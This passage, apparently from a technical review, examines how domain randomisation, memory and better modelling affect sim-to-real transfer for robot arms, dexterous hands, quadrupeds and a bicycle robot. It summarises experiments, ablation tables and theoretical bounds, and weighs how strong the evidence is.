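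| Policy | Success in randomised simulation | Success on the real arm | Real trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 91% | 89% | 28 |
| Feedforward, given the last eight states and actions | 87% | 70% | 20 |
| Feedforward | 83% | 67% | 12 |
| Feedforward, trained without randomisation | 51% | 0% | 10 |

Randomisation clearly helps, but the benefit of memory on the real arm is less certain, because the LSTM's lead over the other two randomised policies is only about one and a half standard errors. If the lead is real, it may be because eight steps cover only a third of a second, whereas an LSTM can retain information for the whole episode.

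Peng and colleagues then trained LSTM policies with some parameters held fixed. The largest losses came from parameters that are easy to overlook. Training without sensor noise reduced success on the real arm from 89% to 25%. Fixing the interval between actions reduced it to 29%, although the random part of the interval had averaged only 1 to 8 milliseconds on top of a fixed 40. Success fell to 48% with the puck's friction fixed and to 64% with the arm's masses fixed. The original policy also succeeded in 91% of trials when the team attached a packet of crisps to the underside of the puck, a change that no training simulator contained.

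### Turning a block in the hand

A hand is much harder to simulate than a pushing arm, because fingers continually make and break contact with the object. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) used the Shadow Dexterous Hand, which has five fingers and 24 joints moved by motors through tendons. The hand had to turn a block to one target orientation after another, and a trial ended when it dropped the block, spent 80 seconds on one target or reached 50 targets in a row.

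The team calibrated the simulator, but its structure was still wrong. It applied torque directly to the joints instead of through tendons, and it treated the fingertips as rigid. They randomised almost everything they could:

| Group | What varied |
|---|---|
| Physics, redrawn each episode | Block size by 5%, masses by 50%, friction by 30%, joint damping from 0.3 to 3 times, motor gain from 0.75 to 1.5 times, joint limits, gravity |
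| Effects missing from the simulator | Play in the motors, delayed and noisy actions, tracking markers that vanish briefly, small random forces on the block |
| Observation noise | One random offset per episode, plus fresh noise at every step |
| Appearance, for the version with cameras | Camera positions, lighting, materials and textures |

The policy also received no data from sensors that could not be simulated well. The hand has touch sensors in its fingertips, but their readings change with air pressure and temperature, so the policy received only the fingertip positions and the block's position and orientation.

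To find out which kinds of variation mattered, the team trained five LSTM policies and ran each one ten times on the real hand. They alternated between the policies in case the hand changed during testing.

| Training simulator | Mean targets in a row | Median | Best trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| All randomisations | 18.8 | 13 | 50 |
| No observation noise | 15.1 | 8.5 | 45 |
| No physics randomisation | 3.5 | 2 | 7 |
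| No added effects | 3.5 | 2 | 16 |
| No randomisation | 1.1 | 0 | 6 |

Removing either the physics randomisation or the added effects eliminated most of the performance, so neither could replace the other. The effect of observation noise is unclear in these trials, which used a very precise motion-capture system to track the block. When cameras tracked the block instead, removing the noise reduced the median from 11.5 to 3.5.

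Even the best policy was erratic on the real hand, where its ten trials ranged from 1 target to 50. Its median there was 13, compared with 50 in simulation. Randomisation also increased the simulated experience needed to learn the task from about 3 years to about 100, and the computing time on more than 6,000 processor cores from 1.5 hours to 50. The policy did worse with other objects. After further training on an eight-sided prism, it reached a median of 5 targets, and with a sphere it never reached more than a few, perhaps because none of the randomised parameters concerned rolling.

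Memory also made a large difference in the tests on the real hand, where the LSTM policy had a median of 13 and a feedforward policy trained in the same way had 3.5. However, the team tested these policies at different times, and the hand often broke and needed repairs that changed its behaviour. When Akkaya and colleagues ran the same 2018 LSTM policy a year later, after modifying the hand, its median was only 2, so changes in the hardware can matter as much as memory seemed to. The simulated results are better evidence that memory helps. Without randomisation, the two types of network learned the task equally fast and equally well. With randomisation, the LSTM did clearly better, as one would expect if it used its memory to work out which version of the simulator it was in.

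### Automatic domain randomisation

The 2018 ranges took months of manual adjustment, and they no longer suited the modified hand. For the Rubik's Cube project, Akkaya and colleagues developed automatic domain randomisation (ADR), which widens each range as the policy improves. Each parameter $\lambda_i$ has a uniform distribution between a lower end $\phi_i^L$ and an upper end $\phi_i^H$. Both start at the calibrated value, so at first there is no randomisation. The algorithm then repeats these steps:

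1. Pick one parameter at random, and one end of its range.
2. Set the parameter to exactly that value, draw all the others from their current ranges, and run the policy.
3. Record the number of targets reached in a list kept for that end of the range.
4. Once the list has $m$ entries, compute their average and clear the list.
5. If the average is at least an upper threshold $t_H$, move that end outwards by a fixed step. If it is at or below a lower threshold $t_L$, move it inwards. Otherwise leave it alone.

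Between these tests, the algorithm draws every parameter from its current range and uses the episodes only for training. Testing at the ends matters because an average over the whole range could conceal failures at the edge. To measure progress, the team used the average logarithm of the range widths,

$$\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^{d}\log\big(\phi_i^H-\phi_i^L\big),$$

where $d$ is the number of parameters. An increase of 0.1 means that the ranges are about 11% wider on average.

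ADR uses no data from the real system. It widens a range because the policy can handle the extra variation, regardless of how uncertain the real value is. By contrast, Fujinami and colleagues shrink their ranges as data accumulate, and later methods fit the ranges to measurements on the robot. The gradual widening in ADR also speeds up learning. When Akkaya and colleagues trained new policies from scratch on ranges fixed at the widths that ADR had reached, the policies learned more slowly than with ADR, and slowest on the widest ranges.

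The team first tested ADR on the block. The widths below are relative to the earliest ADR policy, and each real-world result comes from ten trials.

| Ranges | Training time | Relative width | Mean in simulation | Mean on the hand | Median on the hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set by hand | 13.8 days | at most 1.7 | 42.5 | 2.7 | 1 |
| ADR, early | 0.6 days | 1.0 | 21.0 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| ADR, middle | 4.4 days | 2.1 | 34.4 | 3.2 | 2 |
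| ADR, late | 13.8 days | 2.7 | 40.5 | 13.3 | 11.5 |
| ADR, longer run at larger scale | not given | 3.3 | 45.0 | 16.0 | 12.5 |
| ADR, best long run | not given | 3.6 | 46.7 | 32.0 | 42 |

The first and fourth rows are directly comparable, because those two policies had the same network, computing power and training time. They scored almost equally in simulation with the hand-set ranges, but on the real hand the ADR policy reached five times as many targets. The comparison somewhat favours ADR, because nobody had updated the hand-set ranges for the modified hardware.

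Elsewhere in the table, wider ranges coincide with longer training, so the figures cannot separate their effects. The two long runs differ by only 9% in average width, but their medians are 12.5 and 42. Longer training, or chance in ten trials, probably explains more of that jump than the extra variation does.

### The Rubik's Cube

Existing software works out how to solve a Rubik's Cube, so the hand only had to make two kinds of move: turning the top face, and flipping the whole cube to bring another face to the top. The simulated cube consisted of 26 rigid pieces whose shapes and friction determined how the faces turned. The team calibrated the cube only roughly and relied on ADR to compensate for the errors.

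In each trial the hand started with a solved cube and scrambled it, which is as hard as solving it. Every trial used the same official competition scramble, which required 43 moves (26 quarter-turns and 17 flips). The team counted 22 moves as half a scramble.

| Policy | Sensing of the faces | Mean moves | Half scramble | Full scramble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges set by hand, two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
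| ADR, two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| ADR, months of training | Sensors in the cube | 17.8 | 30% | 10% |
| ADR, best policy | Sensors in the cube | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
| ADR, best policy | Cameras only | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

Each row covers ten trials, so the best full-scramble result is two successes. Both relied on a cube with built-in sensors that reported its face angles. With cameras alone, the hand never completed the sequence. Most scrambles need fewer quarter-turns than this one, so a typical solve would be easier.

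The best policies accumulated about 13,000 years of simulated experience over several months. Better modelling, as well as randomisation, contributed to the success on the cube. In the real hand, the two outer joints of each finger bend one after the other, whereas the 2018 simulator bent them together. Adding a simulated tendon and recalibrating the joints improved performance significantly.

The team also disturbed the real hand while it worked. They put a rubber glove on it, tied fingers together, covered the hand and cube with a blanket, and poked the cube with a pen and a toy giraffe. The policy still completed several turns and flips under each disturbance. The team did not count successes, so this shows only that none of the disturbances stopped the policy completely.

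### What the memory stores

The hidden state might help because it lets the policy work out the properties of its particular hand and cube and adjust to them, which control engineers call online system identification. Akkaya and colleagues tested this idea in 10,000 simulated trials, in each of which the policy attempted 50 successive flips. The first flip took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which settled at about 4 seconds each. The averages included only trials that reached 50 flips, because losing the harder simulations partway through would have made the policy seem to improve.

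After the 10th and 30th flips, the team interfered in one of three ways. Erasing the hidden state left the hand and cube unchanged, but the next flip took longer, and the policy then sped up again. Redrawing the simulator's parameters caused a similar slowdown and more drops, presumably because the policy was still acting on what it had learned about the old parameters. Disabling a joint caused a jump in failures that gradually subsided, but a policy that lost a joint mid-trial never performed quite as well as one that had lacked it from the start. Stored information can therefore make a policy perform worse when the system changes, and this problem is more serious in option hedging.

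The team also trained a small separate network to predict from the hidden state whether a parameter was above or below its average. Its accuracy was near chance at the start of an episode. Within a few seconds, accuracy exceeded 80% for the cube's size but was only 50% to 60% for its mass, which matters less for turning a face. With block-turning policies, accuracy on size after 4.8 seconds rose from 68% for the narrowest randomisation ranges to 83% for ranges about three times as wide.

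Correct guesses show that the hidden state contains the information, but not that the policy uses it. The erasure test shows that the policy uses its memory for something, but a reset also deletes information about the current manoeuvre, so the slowdown alone does not prove identification. The gradual improvement over several flips is harder to explain without identification.

### A theory of randomisation with memory

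Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, analysed how much performance a policy can lose when the system it is controlling has to be inferred from experience. Their simulator is a set of $M$ models that differ in how actions change the state. At the start of each episode, the simulator picks one model at random, with equal probabilities, and keeps it for $H$ steps without revealing which it is. The real system is one of the $M$. Training produces the policy with the highest average return among all policies that may use the entire history of the episode. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* later used the same framework.

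The shortfall is the best return any policy could achieve on the real system minus the trained policy's return there. If each step earns at most 1, the shortfall over $H$ steps cannot exceed $H$. A useful bound on the shortfall must therefore grow more slowly than $H$, so that the loss per step approaches zero as episodes get longer.

An invented example shows why this requires memory. A robot has two buttons, and only one of them lights a lamp for the next step. The task has two versions, one for each working button, and the version is fixed for the episode. Each step with the lamp lit earns 1. A robot that sees only whether the lamp is lit cannot keep it lit more than half the time in both versions, so its shortfall is about $H/2$ in at least one of them. A robot that remembers which button it pressed can switch after one failure, so it loses at most one step.

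The proof for the general case starts from a policy that someone designs by hand, with a shortfall of at most $C$ in every one of the $M$ models. Its average shortfall is then at most $C$. The trained policy has the highest average return, so its average shortfall is also at most $C$. No shortfall can be negative, because no policy does better than the best one for a given model. The $M$ shortfalls therefore add up to at most $MC$, and the one for the real system cannot exceed that total:

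$$\text{shortfall of the trained policy}\;\le\;M\,C.$$

This step limits how far averaging can sacrifice one model for the sake of the others. It remains to find a good hand-designed policy. If every pair of models differs clearly somewhere, by at least $\delta$ in the probabilities of the next state, the designed policy goes to the places where they differ, tries actions there until it has identified the model, and then acts optimally. Its losses come almost entirely from identification, so the bound for the trained policy grows only with powers of $\log H$:

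$$O\!\left(\frac{D\,M^3\log(MH)\,\log^2(SMH/\delta)}{\delta^4}\right).$$

Here $S$ is the number of states and $D$ is the diameter, the average number of steps needed to travel between the two states that are furthest apart. If some models are almost identical, the policy may never be able to tell them apart. Chen and colleagues then use a learning algorithm as the designed policy, and obtain

$$O\!\left(D\sqrt{M^3H\log(MH)}\right).$$

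The loss per step still shrinks, roughly as $1/\sqrt H$. They also prove that for any policy there is a set of models in which the shortfall is at least of order $\sqrt{DMH}$, so no method can improve on the $\sqrt H$ growth in general.

When the parameters vary continuously, the simulator never draws the real values exactly. The bound then assumes that the policy's return changes smoothly among models close to the real one, and divides by the probability of drawing such a model. Adding parameters can make that probability tiny. If each of the 95 parameters in the puck experiment had to fall within a particular tenth of its range, the probability would be $10^{-95}$. In practice, many parameters barely affect the task, so models with different parameters can still behave similarly.

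The theory explains the role of memory better than it predicts performance. With 100 models and a diameter of 10 steps, and ignoring the constant factor, the $\sqrt H$ bound is looser than the trivial bound of $H$ until an episode lasts about 2.6 billion steps, which is more than six years at the cube hand's 12.5 actions per second.

Its assumptions also exclude much of what happened on the real hand. The real system must be one of the simulated models, which rules out structural errors such as the missing tendons. Training must find the policy with the best average performance across those models, which reinforcement learning does not guarantee. The diameter must be finite, which means the robot must be able to recover from any state. A hand that has dropped a cube cannot pick it up again, so it violates this assumption. Chen and colleagues show that without the assumption, the shortfall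 can grow in proportion to $H$.

### Appearance and geometry in general-purpose robot policies

Many recent arm policies are vision-language-action models, which take a camera image and a written instruction and output the next movements. Developers usually start from a large network trained on text and images and train it to imitate demonstrations. In *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured which kinds of randomisation help such a model when all the demonstrations come from a simulator. Their two-armed robot had to ring a bell, place a cup, hit a block with a hammer, stack two bowls and handle two bottles.

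For each task and each type of randomisation, they trained on 100 simulated demonstrations. Three types changed appearance by varying the background textures, the lighting or the irrelevant objects on the table. The other two changed geometry by shifting the camera or altering the table's height. They then tested the policies on a real robot under different tablecloths, lights, objects and positions, in more than 10,000 trials across the study. The last column below shows the average success rate across the five tasks.

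| Randomised in training | Bell | Hammer | Average of five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.7% | 0.0% | 7.2% |
| Irrelevant objects | 3.1% | 0.0% | 8.4% |
| Lighting | 12.3% | 4.6% | 12.9% |
| Background | 11.5% | 2.7% | 15.4% |
| Camera position | 23.5% | 4.6% | 20.8% |
| Table height | 36.9% | 6.5% | 26.6% |
| Table height, camera and background | 47.7% | 8.5% | 34.2% |
| All five | 49.7% | 11.5% | 37.8% |

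Varying table height alone helped more than varying any single aspect of appearance in all five tasks. Varying camera position did so in four and tied in the hammer task. Jin and colleagues suggest that geometric variation strengthens the link between the camera image and the required arm movement. This seems to conflict with Tobin's experiment, in which textures were essential and camera position was a minor factor, but the two systems had different jobs. Tobin's network only estimated a position, with the table at a fixed height, and separate software moved the arm. A vision-language-action model controls the joints itself, so an error in judging height directly affects the movement. It was also trained on many real images before its robot training, which may already make it less sensitive to texture.

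The ranking depends on the chosen ranges, since a change of wallpaper and a shift of the camera have no common scale. The study also has no result for the three appearance factors combined. Even the full set left the hammer task at 11.5%.

Jin and colleagues then redrew some factors every frame instead of once per episode. Average real-world success rose by about 6 percentage points each for camera position and background, and by about 1 point for lighting. In the linear regulator, however, redrawing the parameter at every step removed most of the benefit, because errors in the dynamics do their harm by persisting. A background does not affect the motion, and changing it constantly prevents the network from using it as a cue. This network also chooses its movements from the current image alone, so it could not have used an unchanging background to identify anything.

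Reinforcement learning helped about as much as randomisation. With a slightly modified model, imitation of unvaried demonstrations gave an average real-world success rate of 5.6%. Further training with reinforcement learning in the same unvaried simulator raised this to 33.4%, and the same training with randomisation raised it to 42.8%. This is probably because the policy makes mistakes during reinforcement learning that the demonstrations never contained, and learns to recover from them.

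### Robot hands since 2019

The basic method for training hands has lasted, but it now needs much less computing. *Isaac Gym* (2021), a simulator that runs on graphics processors, took under 6 hours to train an LSTM policy to reach 37 simulated block targets in a row, compared with about 17 hours for OpenAI's system. *DexMimicAnything* (2026) reports training in 16,384 simulated environments at once on a single graphics processor. It draws physical parameters once per environment, adds fresh sensor noise at each step, and phases in random forces and missing observations over the first part of training. *Dex-One2Many* (2026) still combines an LSTM policy with randomised physics, and gives the second network privileged information from the simulator, as Peng and colleagues did.

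Developers still use automatic domain randomisation (ADR). *AnyViewDex* (2026) includes a version that scales physical parameters through 50 levels of difficulty. *EigenDEXplore* (2026) uses ADR to compare ways of exploring hand movements, and measures the width of the randomisation ranges by the same average logarithm. Its best method turned a large cube to an average of 12.3 targets in a row, in simulation only.

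Several teams now measure the hand first and randomise over what the measurements leave uncertain. *WM-Craftnet* (2026) moved each joint of a real hand back and forth and matched the simulator to the response, with an average error below 0.2 degrees. It then randomised friction and motor gains to cover the remaining mismatch. *Ego2Real* (2026) uses a similar method for two hands, with a random command delay and joint offset in each episode to represent remaining calibration errors. Touch sensing, which OpenAI had avoided, has returned in a simplified form. *DexMani* (2026) gives the policy only a yes-or-no contact signal from each sensor, and training adds noise to the simulated force before converting it to that signal.

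Timing errors matter as much here as they did for the puck. In *Towards Human-level Dexterous Teleoperation* (2026), the simulator randomly withholds new commands from some joints, which keep following their old ones. This imitates the real hand's motors, which lag and occasionally miss commands. Of the measures the team tested for transfer to the real hand, this one helped most.

It is not known how well these results would hold up in another laboratory. He and Xu graded the main claims of 185 robot-learning papers and found no independent replication. Only 15 of the papers both included a controlled comparison and reported how much the results varied. He and Xu also describe the choice of randomisation ranges as still largely empirical.

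A published list of ranges may not match the values the simulator used. In *Aero Hand Open* (2026), where a tendon-driven hand turns a cube, the code included a routine that drew a random friction and mass for the cube. Other code overwrote both values before they reached the simulator, so every policy trained with a friction of 0.3 and a mass of 69.2 grams. *Aero Hand Open* lists both parameters as not randomised.

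## The Laikago quadruped: when randomisation is neither needed nor enough

Studies of four-legged robots have produced conflicting evidence about whether a walking policy needs randomised physics. Between 2018 and 2020, four teams moved policies from a simulator to a real robot, and each reported a different requirement. Two of them used the same model of robot, the Laikago, and reached opposite conclusions.

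### Motor models, delays and adaptation

The earliest of the four studies used the Minitaur, a small robot whose eight motors drive its legs without gears. In *Sim-to-Real*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2018) wanted it to trot and gallop. Their first simulator used a crude motor model and returned sensor readings without delay. Training in this simulator produced only a slow walk, and the real robot fell over immediately.

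Tan and colleagues found two structural errors in the simulator. It assumed that a motor's torque is proportional to its current, as in an ideal motor, but a real motor's torque levels off at high current. With this error, the real robot often sank to its feet or could not lift them. The simulator also had no delay, whereas on the robot 15 to 19 milliseconds passed between a command and the reading that showed its effect. Because a delayed correction arrives after the leg has moved, a policy that damps a wobble in simulation can amplify it on the robot.

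The team then trained trotting policies in the original simulator, in the same simulator with random shoves, and in a corrected simulator with random shoves. They trained 100 controllers for each setup, picked the three with the best simulated returns, and ran each one on the robot three times. All three groups did well in simulation, but only the policies from the corrected simulator did well on the robot. Leaving out either the motor model or the delay made the policies fail again.

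After both corrections, randomisation narrowed the remaining gap. In the best group, the robot trotted more than three metres without falling in all nine runs. Randomisation also lowered the average return across a range of simulated test conditions, and Tan and colleagues advised using it "only when necessary".

Shoves differ from randomised parameters, although Tan and colleagues found that the two had similar effects. *Policy Transfer with Strategy Optimization* (2018) tested randomised parameters directly, in a sim-to-sim test. It trained a policy on a simulated Minitaur with randomised dynamics and torque proportional to current, then moved the policy to a second simulator in which torque levelled off. The robot again sank towards the ground. Randomising motor strength would not reproduce this levelling off, because it scales torque by the same factor at every current, while the real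 curve flattens only at high current.

The joints of the 32 kg ANYmal are harder to model, since each contains a motor, a gearbox and a spring, and commands pass through several layers of software. In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) replaced the motor equations with a small neural network. It predicts a joint's torque from the joint's velocity and the gap between its commanded and actual angles, both now and 10 and 20 milliseconds earlier. Less than four minutes of recorded movement supplied over a million training examples. On data from walking policies, the network's error was about 1 newton metre, compared with 5.7 for a model that assumed an ideal motor, in joints that can produce 40.

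Hwangbo and colleagues trained policies with three motor models and otherwise identical procedures, which included randomising the masses by 15% and the centres of mass by 2 cm. With the learned motor network, the robot walked, and a policy trained for speed reached 1.5 metres per second, 25% above ANYmal's previous record. With ideal motors, or with equations the team had tuned by hand for more than a week, the robot's limbs shook violently and it fell before completing a step, so randomisation could not compensate for a poor motor model. It is unclear whether the good model also needed randomisation, because only the motor model varied. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) also reports significant trouble transferring policies to a Unitree Go1 quadruped before a motor network of this kind was added.

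In *Learning Agile Robotic Locomotion Skills by Imitating Animals*, Peng, Coumans and colleagues (2020) trained the Laikago, which has three motors in each leg, to copy movements recorded from a dog or drawn by animators. Without randomisation, most skills failed on the real robot. With policies trained on randomised masses, motor strength, friction and delay, the robot could step in place and sidestep, but it was prone to falling when it paced or spun.

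The team therefore let the policy adapt. During training, a second network compressed the simulator's parameters into a short list of numbers, $z$, which the policy received as an extra input. On the real robot, whose parameters are unknown, a search program tried different values of $z$ and concentrated on those that earned high returns. The search took about 50 trials per policy, each lasting five to ten seconds. The adapted policies beat the others on most skills.

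The search keeps whichever behaviour works, so it does not have to identify the robot's physics correctly. Peng and colleagues noted that there might be no parameter setting that matched the real robot. They also limited how much information $z$ could carry, because a policy given the exact parameters can learn movements that work only for those values. Policies trained with a tight limit performed better before adaptation but improved less with it.

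### The Laikago walks without randomisation

A few months later, in *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, Xie, Da and colleagues (2020) trained policies for the same model of robot in a simulator with fixed parameters. The real Laikago walked, trotted and paced using these policies without any adaptation. In a trot, diagonally opposite legs swing together, and in a pace, both legs on one side do.

The policy started from a rough sketch of each gait, with the feet rising along a sine curve, and adjusted the target angle $\theta^{\ast}$ of each joint. A simple controller then turned the target into a torque:

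$$\tau = k_p(\theta^{\ast}-\theta)-k_d\,\dot\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the joint's actual angle and $\dot\theta$ its velocity. The gain $k_p$ works like the stiffness of a spring that pulls the joint towards its target, and $k_d$ damps the motion. Xie and colleagues used a soft spring, with $k_p=40$ newton metres per radian. A separate program estimated the body's velocity from the motion sensors, joint angles and foot contacts, and passed it to the policy.

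To measure robustness, they increased one disturbance at a time until the robot could no longer keep its balance for ten seconds. The simulated figures below average three policies per gait, and the real ones come from one policy per gait.

| Limit of tolerance | Trot, simulated | Trot, real | Pace, simulated | Pace, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest payload | 9 kg | 10 kg | 20 kg | 8 kg |
| Lowest motor gain (40 in training) | 27 | 27 | 23 | 30 |
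| Longest delay | 17 ms | 16 ms | 17 ms | 16 ms |
| Steepest climb | 11° | 4° | 13° | 4° |
| Steepest descent | 6° | 6° | 11° | 6° |

These margins are wide compared with the likely errors in the simulator. The manufacturer's figure for the body's mass is usually within 5%, and the real delay was typically under 4 milliseconds, so the policies needed little extra protection against either. The simulator still overestimated what the robot could do, especially uphill and when pacing with a load.

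The simulator's parameters never changed during training, but the policy still had to recover continually from small disturbances. The algorithm added random noise to every target angle, with a standard deviation of about 0.08 radians, so that the policy would try different actions. At a gain of 40, that amounts to a random torque of about 3.3 newton metres at each joint. On the real robot, the velocity estimate drifted, which made the Laikago wander when told to step in place. The team corrected this by adding offsets to the estimate while the robot was operating.

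### Two designs that randomisation could not rescue

Xie and colleagues then investigated why the earlier Laikago policies had needed adaptation. They noticed that those policies received no estimate of body velocity and used much stiffer joints, with a gain of 220. They reproduced each difference separately, using a gain of 160 for the stiffer joints because higher values could make their robot unstable.

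They trained each design with and without randomisation. The randomised version varied the mass by 20%, the inertia by 50%, the motor gain by 20 in either direction and the delay from 0 to 20 milliseconds. All columns except the last show simulated limits.

| Policy | Payload | Delay | Sideways push | Climb | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pace, original design | 20 kg | 17 ms | 43 N | 13° | Walked |
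| Pace, no body velocity | 18 kg | 12 ms | 22 N | 4° | Failed |
| Pace, no body velocity, randomised | 9 kg | 38 ms | 13 N | 4° | Failed |
| Trot, original design | 9 kg | 17 ms | 50 N | 11° | Walked |
| Trot, stiff joints | 18 kg | 17 ms | 18 N | 10° | Failed |
| Trot, stiff joints, randomised | 8 kg | 41 ms | 12 N | 12° | Failed |

Randomisation greatly increased the tolerated delay but had little other benefit for either design. The payload limit dropped even though training had varied the mass. A policy trained for good average performance can still fail within its training range. With the randomised pacing policies, for example, the robot fell once the motor gain was below about 30, although training had included gains as low as 20.

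The pacing robot fell sideways. While it stands on the legs of one side, its body behaves roughly like an upside-down pendulum balanced on those feet. If $x$ is the body's sideways distance from the feet, $v$ its sideways velocity and $h$ its height, the direction in which it will fall depends on the sign of

$$x+\frac{v}{\omega},\qquad \omega=\sqrt{g/h},$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. Take a height of 0.4 m, which makes $\omega$ about 5 per second. A body 2 cm to the left of its feet and moving right at 0.05 metres per second will fall back to the left. If it moves right at 0.15 metres per second, it will pass over the feet and fall to the right. The posture is the same at that moment, but the two cases call for opposite corrections.

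Joint movements give some information about this velocity, but evidently not enough. Varying the mass or delay does not supply the missing measurement. Xie and colleagues also pushed the simulated robot sideways during training, but the resulting policies failed in the same way. A policy with a longer memory might infer the velocity from past observations, as some of the hand policies inferred their cube's properties, but this experiment did not include one.

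Giving a policy more observations does not always help it transfer to the robot. Tan and colleagues improved transfer on the Minitaur by removing the motor angles and keeping only the body's tilt and rate of rotation. Policies that also observed the motor angles did better in simulation but worse on the robot, probably because real combinations of readings differed more from those seen in training. An extra measurement is useful when the task depends on it and the simulated readings resemble the real ones.

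The stiff-legged robot failed because of the timing of its footfalls. Suppose a joint must produce 20 newton metres to support the body. The policy sets the target 0.5 radians beyond the joint's actual angle if the gain is 40 (a soft joint), and 0.125 radians beyond it if the gain is 160 (a stiff joint). If the foot lands slightly early or late and the joint is 0.05 radians from where the policy expects it, the torque changes by 2 newton metres (10% of the required torque) with the soft joint and by 8 newton metres (40%) with the stiff one.

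A soft joint mainly applies a force, so the leg gives way when the ground is not where the policy expects it, whereas a stiff joint follows its planned path whether or not the foot has landed. On the real Laikago, the stiff-legged policies sometimes kicked a foot backwards because the planned stance had begun while the foot was still in the air. Hwangbo and colleagues had also chosen a low gain, 50, for ANYmal, and reported that raising it to 80 made no noticeable difference. Problems may therefore begin only at gains well above those either team normally used.

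These tests suggest a plausible but unproven explanation for the conflict between the two Laikago studies. Peng and colleagues used a different simulator and harder movements copied from a dog, and their policies received three recent postures and actions, from which a network could infer some velocity information. Xie and colleagues removed velocity only from the pacing policies and stiffened the joints only for the trotting ones. Nobody has trained policies on the 2020 dog movements with soft joints and a velocity estimate to see whether adaptation becomes unnecessary.

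### The price of randomisation and the benefit of choosing one parameter

When Xie and colleagues added the same randomisation to a trot that already worked, its top speed fell by 18%, from 1.1 to 0.9 metres per second, both in simulation and on the robot. They tested only one set of ranges, so the comparison does not show how the loss grows as the ranges widen. Later experiments with racing drones measured this.

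They then randomised the delay alone, from 0 to 20 milliseconds. The tolerated delay rose from 17 to 32 milliseconds, and tests on the real robot confirmed the result. Unlike the tolerance for low motor gain, this improvement extended well beyond the training range. The Laikago's delay is less than 4 milliseconds, so it did not need this protection, but a policy on a robot with slow electronics might work only with it.

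From these results, Xie and colleagues derived a rule: randomise or remodel only the parameters that matter. The averaging penalty from the linear regulator helps to explain it. When the parameters vary independently, that penalty is a sum with one term for each parameter,

$$\tfrac12\sum_i s_i^2\,D_{ii},$$

where $s_i^2$ is the variance of parameter $i$ and $D_{ii}$ is the curvature of the cost in that parameter. On the real robot, the corresponding harm from an actual error $e_i$ is only about $\tfrac12 e_i^2D_{ii}$, leaving aside the slope term. If $s_i$ is much larger than any likely $e_i$, the policy pays for protection that it will not use.

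The delay gives a rough idea of the mismatch. Under a uniform distribution from 0 to 20 milliseconds, the average squared delay is 133, whereas a real delay of 4 milliseconds or less has a square of at most 16. By this measure, training weighted the delay more than eight times too heavily. (The range runs only upwards from zero, so the slope term would not cancel in an exact calculation.)

An engineer can train a policy on the nominal model, then vary one parameter at a time in simulation until the policy fails. If the failure point is far outside the plausible range of error, randomising that parameter is unlikely to help. If the failure point is within or near that range, the engineer can measure the parameter better, improve the model or randomise. Retesting every parameter afterwards is important because protecting the policy against one error can weaken it against another, as the payload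 limits in the table suggest.

The evidence for this rule is narrow. The simulation tests used three policies per design, the real robustness tests used one policy per gait, and both covered only moderate gaits on a single model of robot. Xie and colleagues expected a larger reality gap for jumping and running. Varying one parameter at a time can also miss harmful combinations, such as a heavy load on a slope with weak motors. The test covers only errors that the simulator can represent. The original Minitaur simulator had no setting for levelling torque, so no search through its parameters would have exposed the problem.

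### A bicycle that fell at once

Training without randomisation works much less well on a newer robot. In *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot*, Jenelten, Ishtaweera and colleagues (2026) trained policies for a two-wheeled robot with a powered rear wheel, a steering fork and two upper-body joints. The robot covered a mountain-bike trail of about one kilometre in Zurich in six separate runs, averaging 3.26 metres per second. The team selected these runs from 79 attempts.

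They also trained a policy with no randomised parameters, no random pushes and no sensor noise. On the real bicycle, policies trained in this way vibrated strongly and fell instantly. In simulation, nothing suggested a problem:

| Training | Average speed, simulated | Survival on easiest trails | Survival on hardest trails |
|---|---|---|---|
| With randomisation and noise | 2.7 m/s | 94% | 78% |
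| Without either | 2.6 m/s | 95% | 88% |

The bicycle policy trained without randomisation survived more often on the hardest trails than the randomised one and was only slightly slower. The Laikago, by contrast, gained speed from training without randomisation. The bicycle comparison used one policy of each kind after a short training run, so the small difference in speed may be due to chance.

The test removed sensor noise as well as variation in the physical parameters, so the real falls do not show that the physical parameters were responsible. A policy trained on perfect readings can learn to react sharply to tiny changes. Real noise would then make its motor commands jump back and forth, which would fit the vibrations. Simulated sensor noise also proved essential in the puck experiment. Training one bicycle policy with noise but fixed physics, and another with varied physics but no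 noise, would separate the two effects.

Other results support selective randomisation. Jenelten and colleagues varied fewer parameters than an earlier project with the same robot, but over wider ranges, and found this easier to tune. Randomising the motor gains brought no clear benefit on the real robot.

They also had to correct how the software sampled friction coefficients. A tyre has a static coefficient, which applies while it grips, and a dynamic one, which applies once it slides and cannot be higher. The standard routine sampled both independently between 0.5 and 1.2, and if the dynamic value exceeded the static one, lowered it to match. Because the ranges were identical, a tyre would have lost no grip when it started to slide in half of the simulated worlds. The team instead sampled the dynamic value first and then a static value between it and 1.2.

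Even so, wheel slip ended 20 of the 67 outdoor runs analysed for failures. Another 14 ended in collisions with roots, thin trunks and other obstacles too small for the robot's height map. The policy could not respond to obstacles missing from its observations, a limitation similar to the missing velocity on the Laikago. The remaining runs ended when the robot left the trail (23) or when its map misrepresented the path ahead (10), often because of vegetation.

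### Learning a correction to the simulator

When no parameter setting makes the simulated robot move like the real one, engineers can learn the difference from real data. The motor network for ANYmal does this one joint at a time. ASAP, a 2025 method described in He and Xu's survey, does it for the whole body of the Unitree G1 humanoid. It runs policies on the real robot, records the motion, and trains a "delta action" model, which alters the commands in the simulator so that the simulated robot moves more like the real one. The policies then train further in the corrected simulator.

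If a policy requests action $a$ in state $s$, the simulator executes

$$a+\Delta(s,a),$$

where $\Delta$ is the learned correction. A randomised motor strength has one value for the whole episode, but $\Delta$ can be large when the knee is bent under load and near zero when the leg swings freely. It can therefore represent an error that depends on posture or speed, which a fixed parameter cannot.

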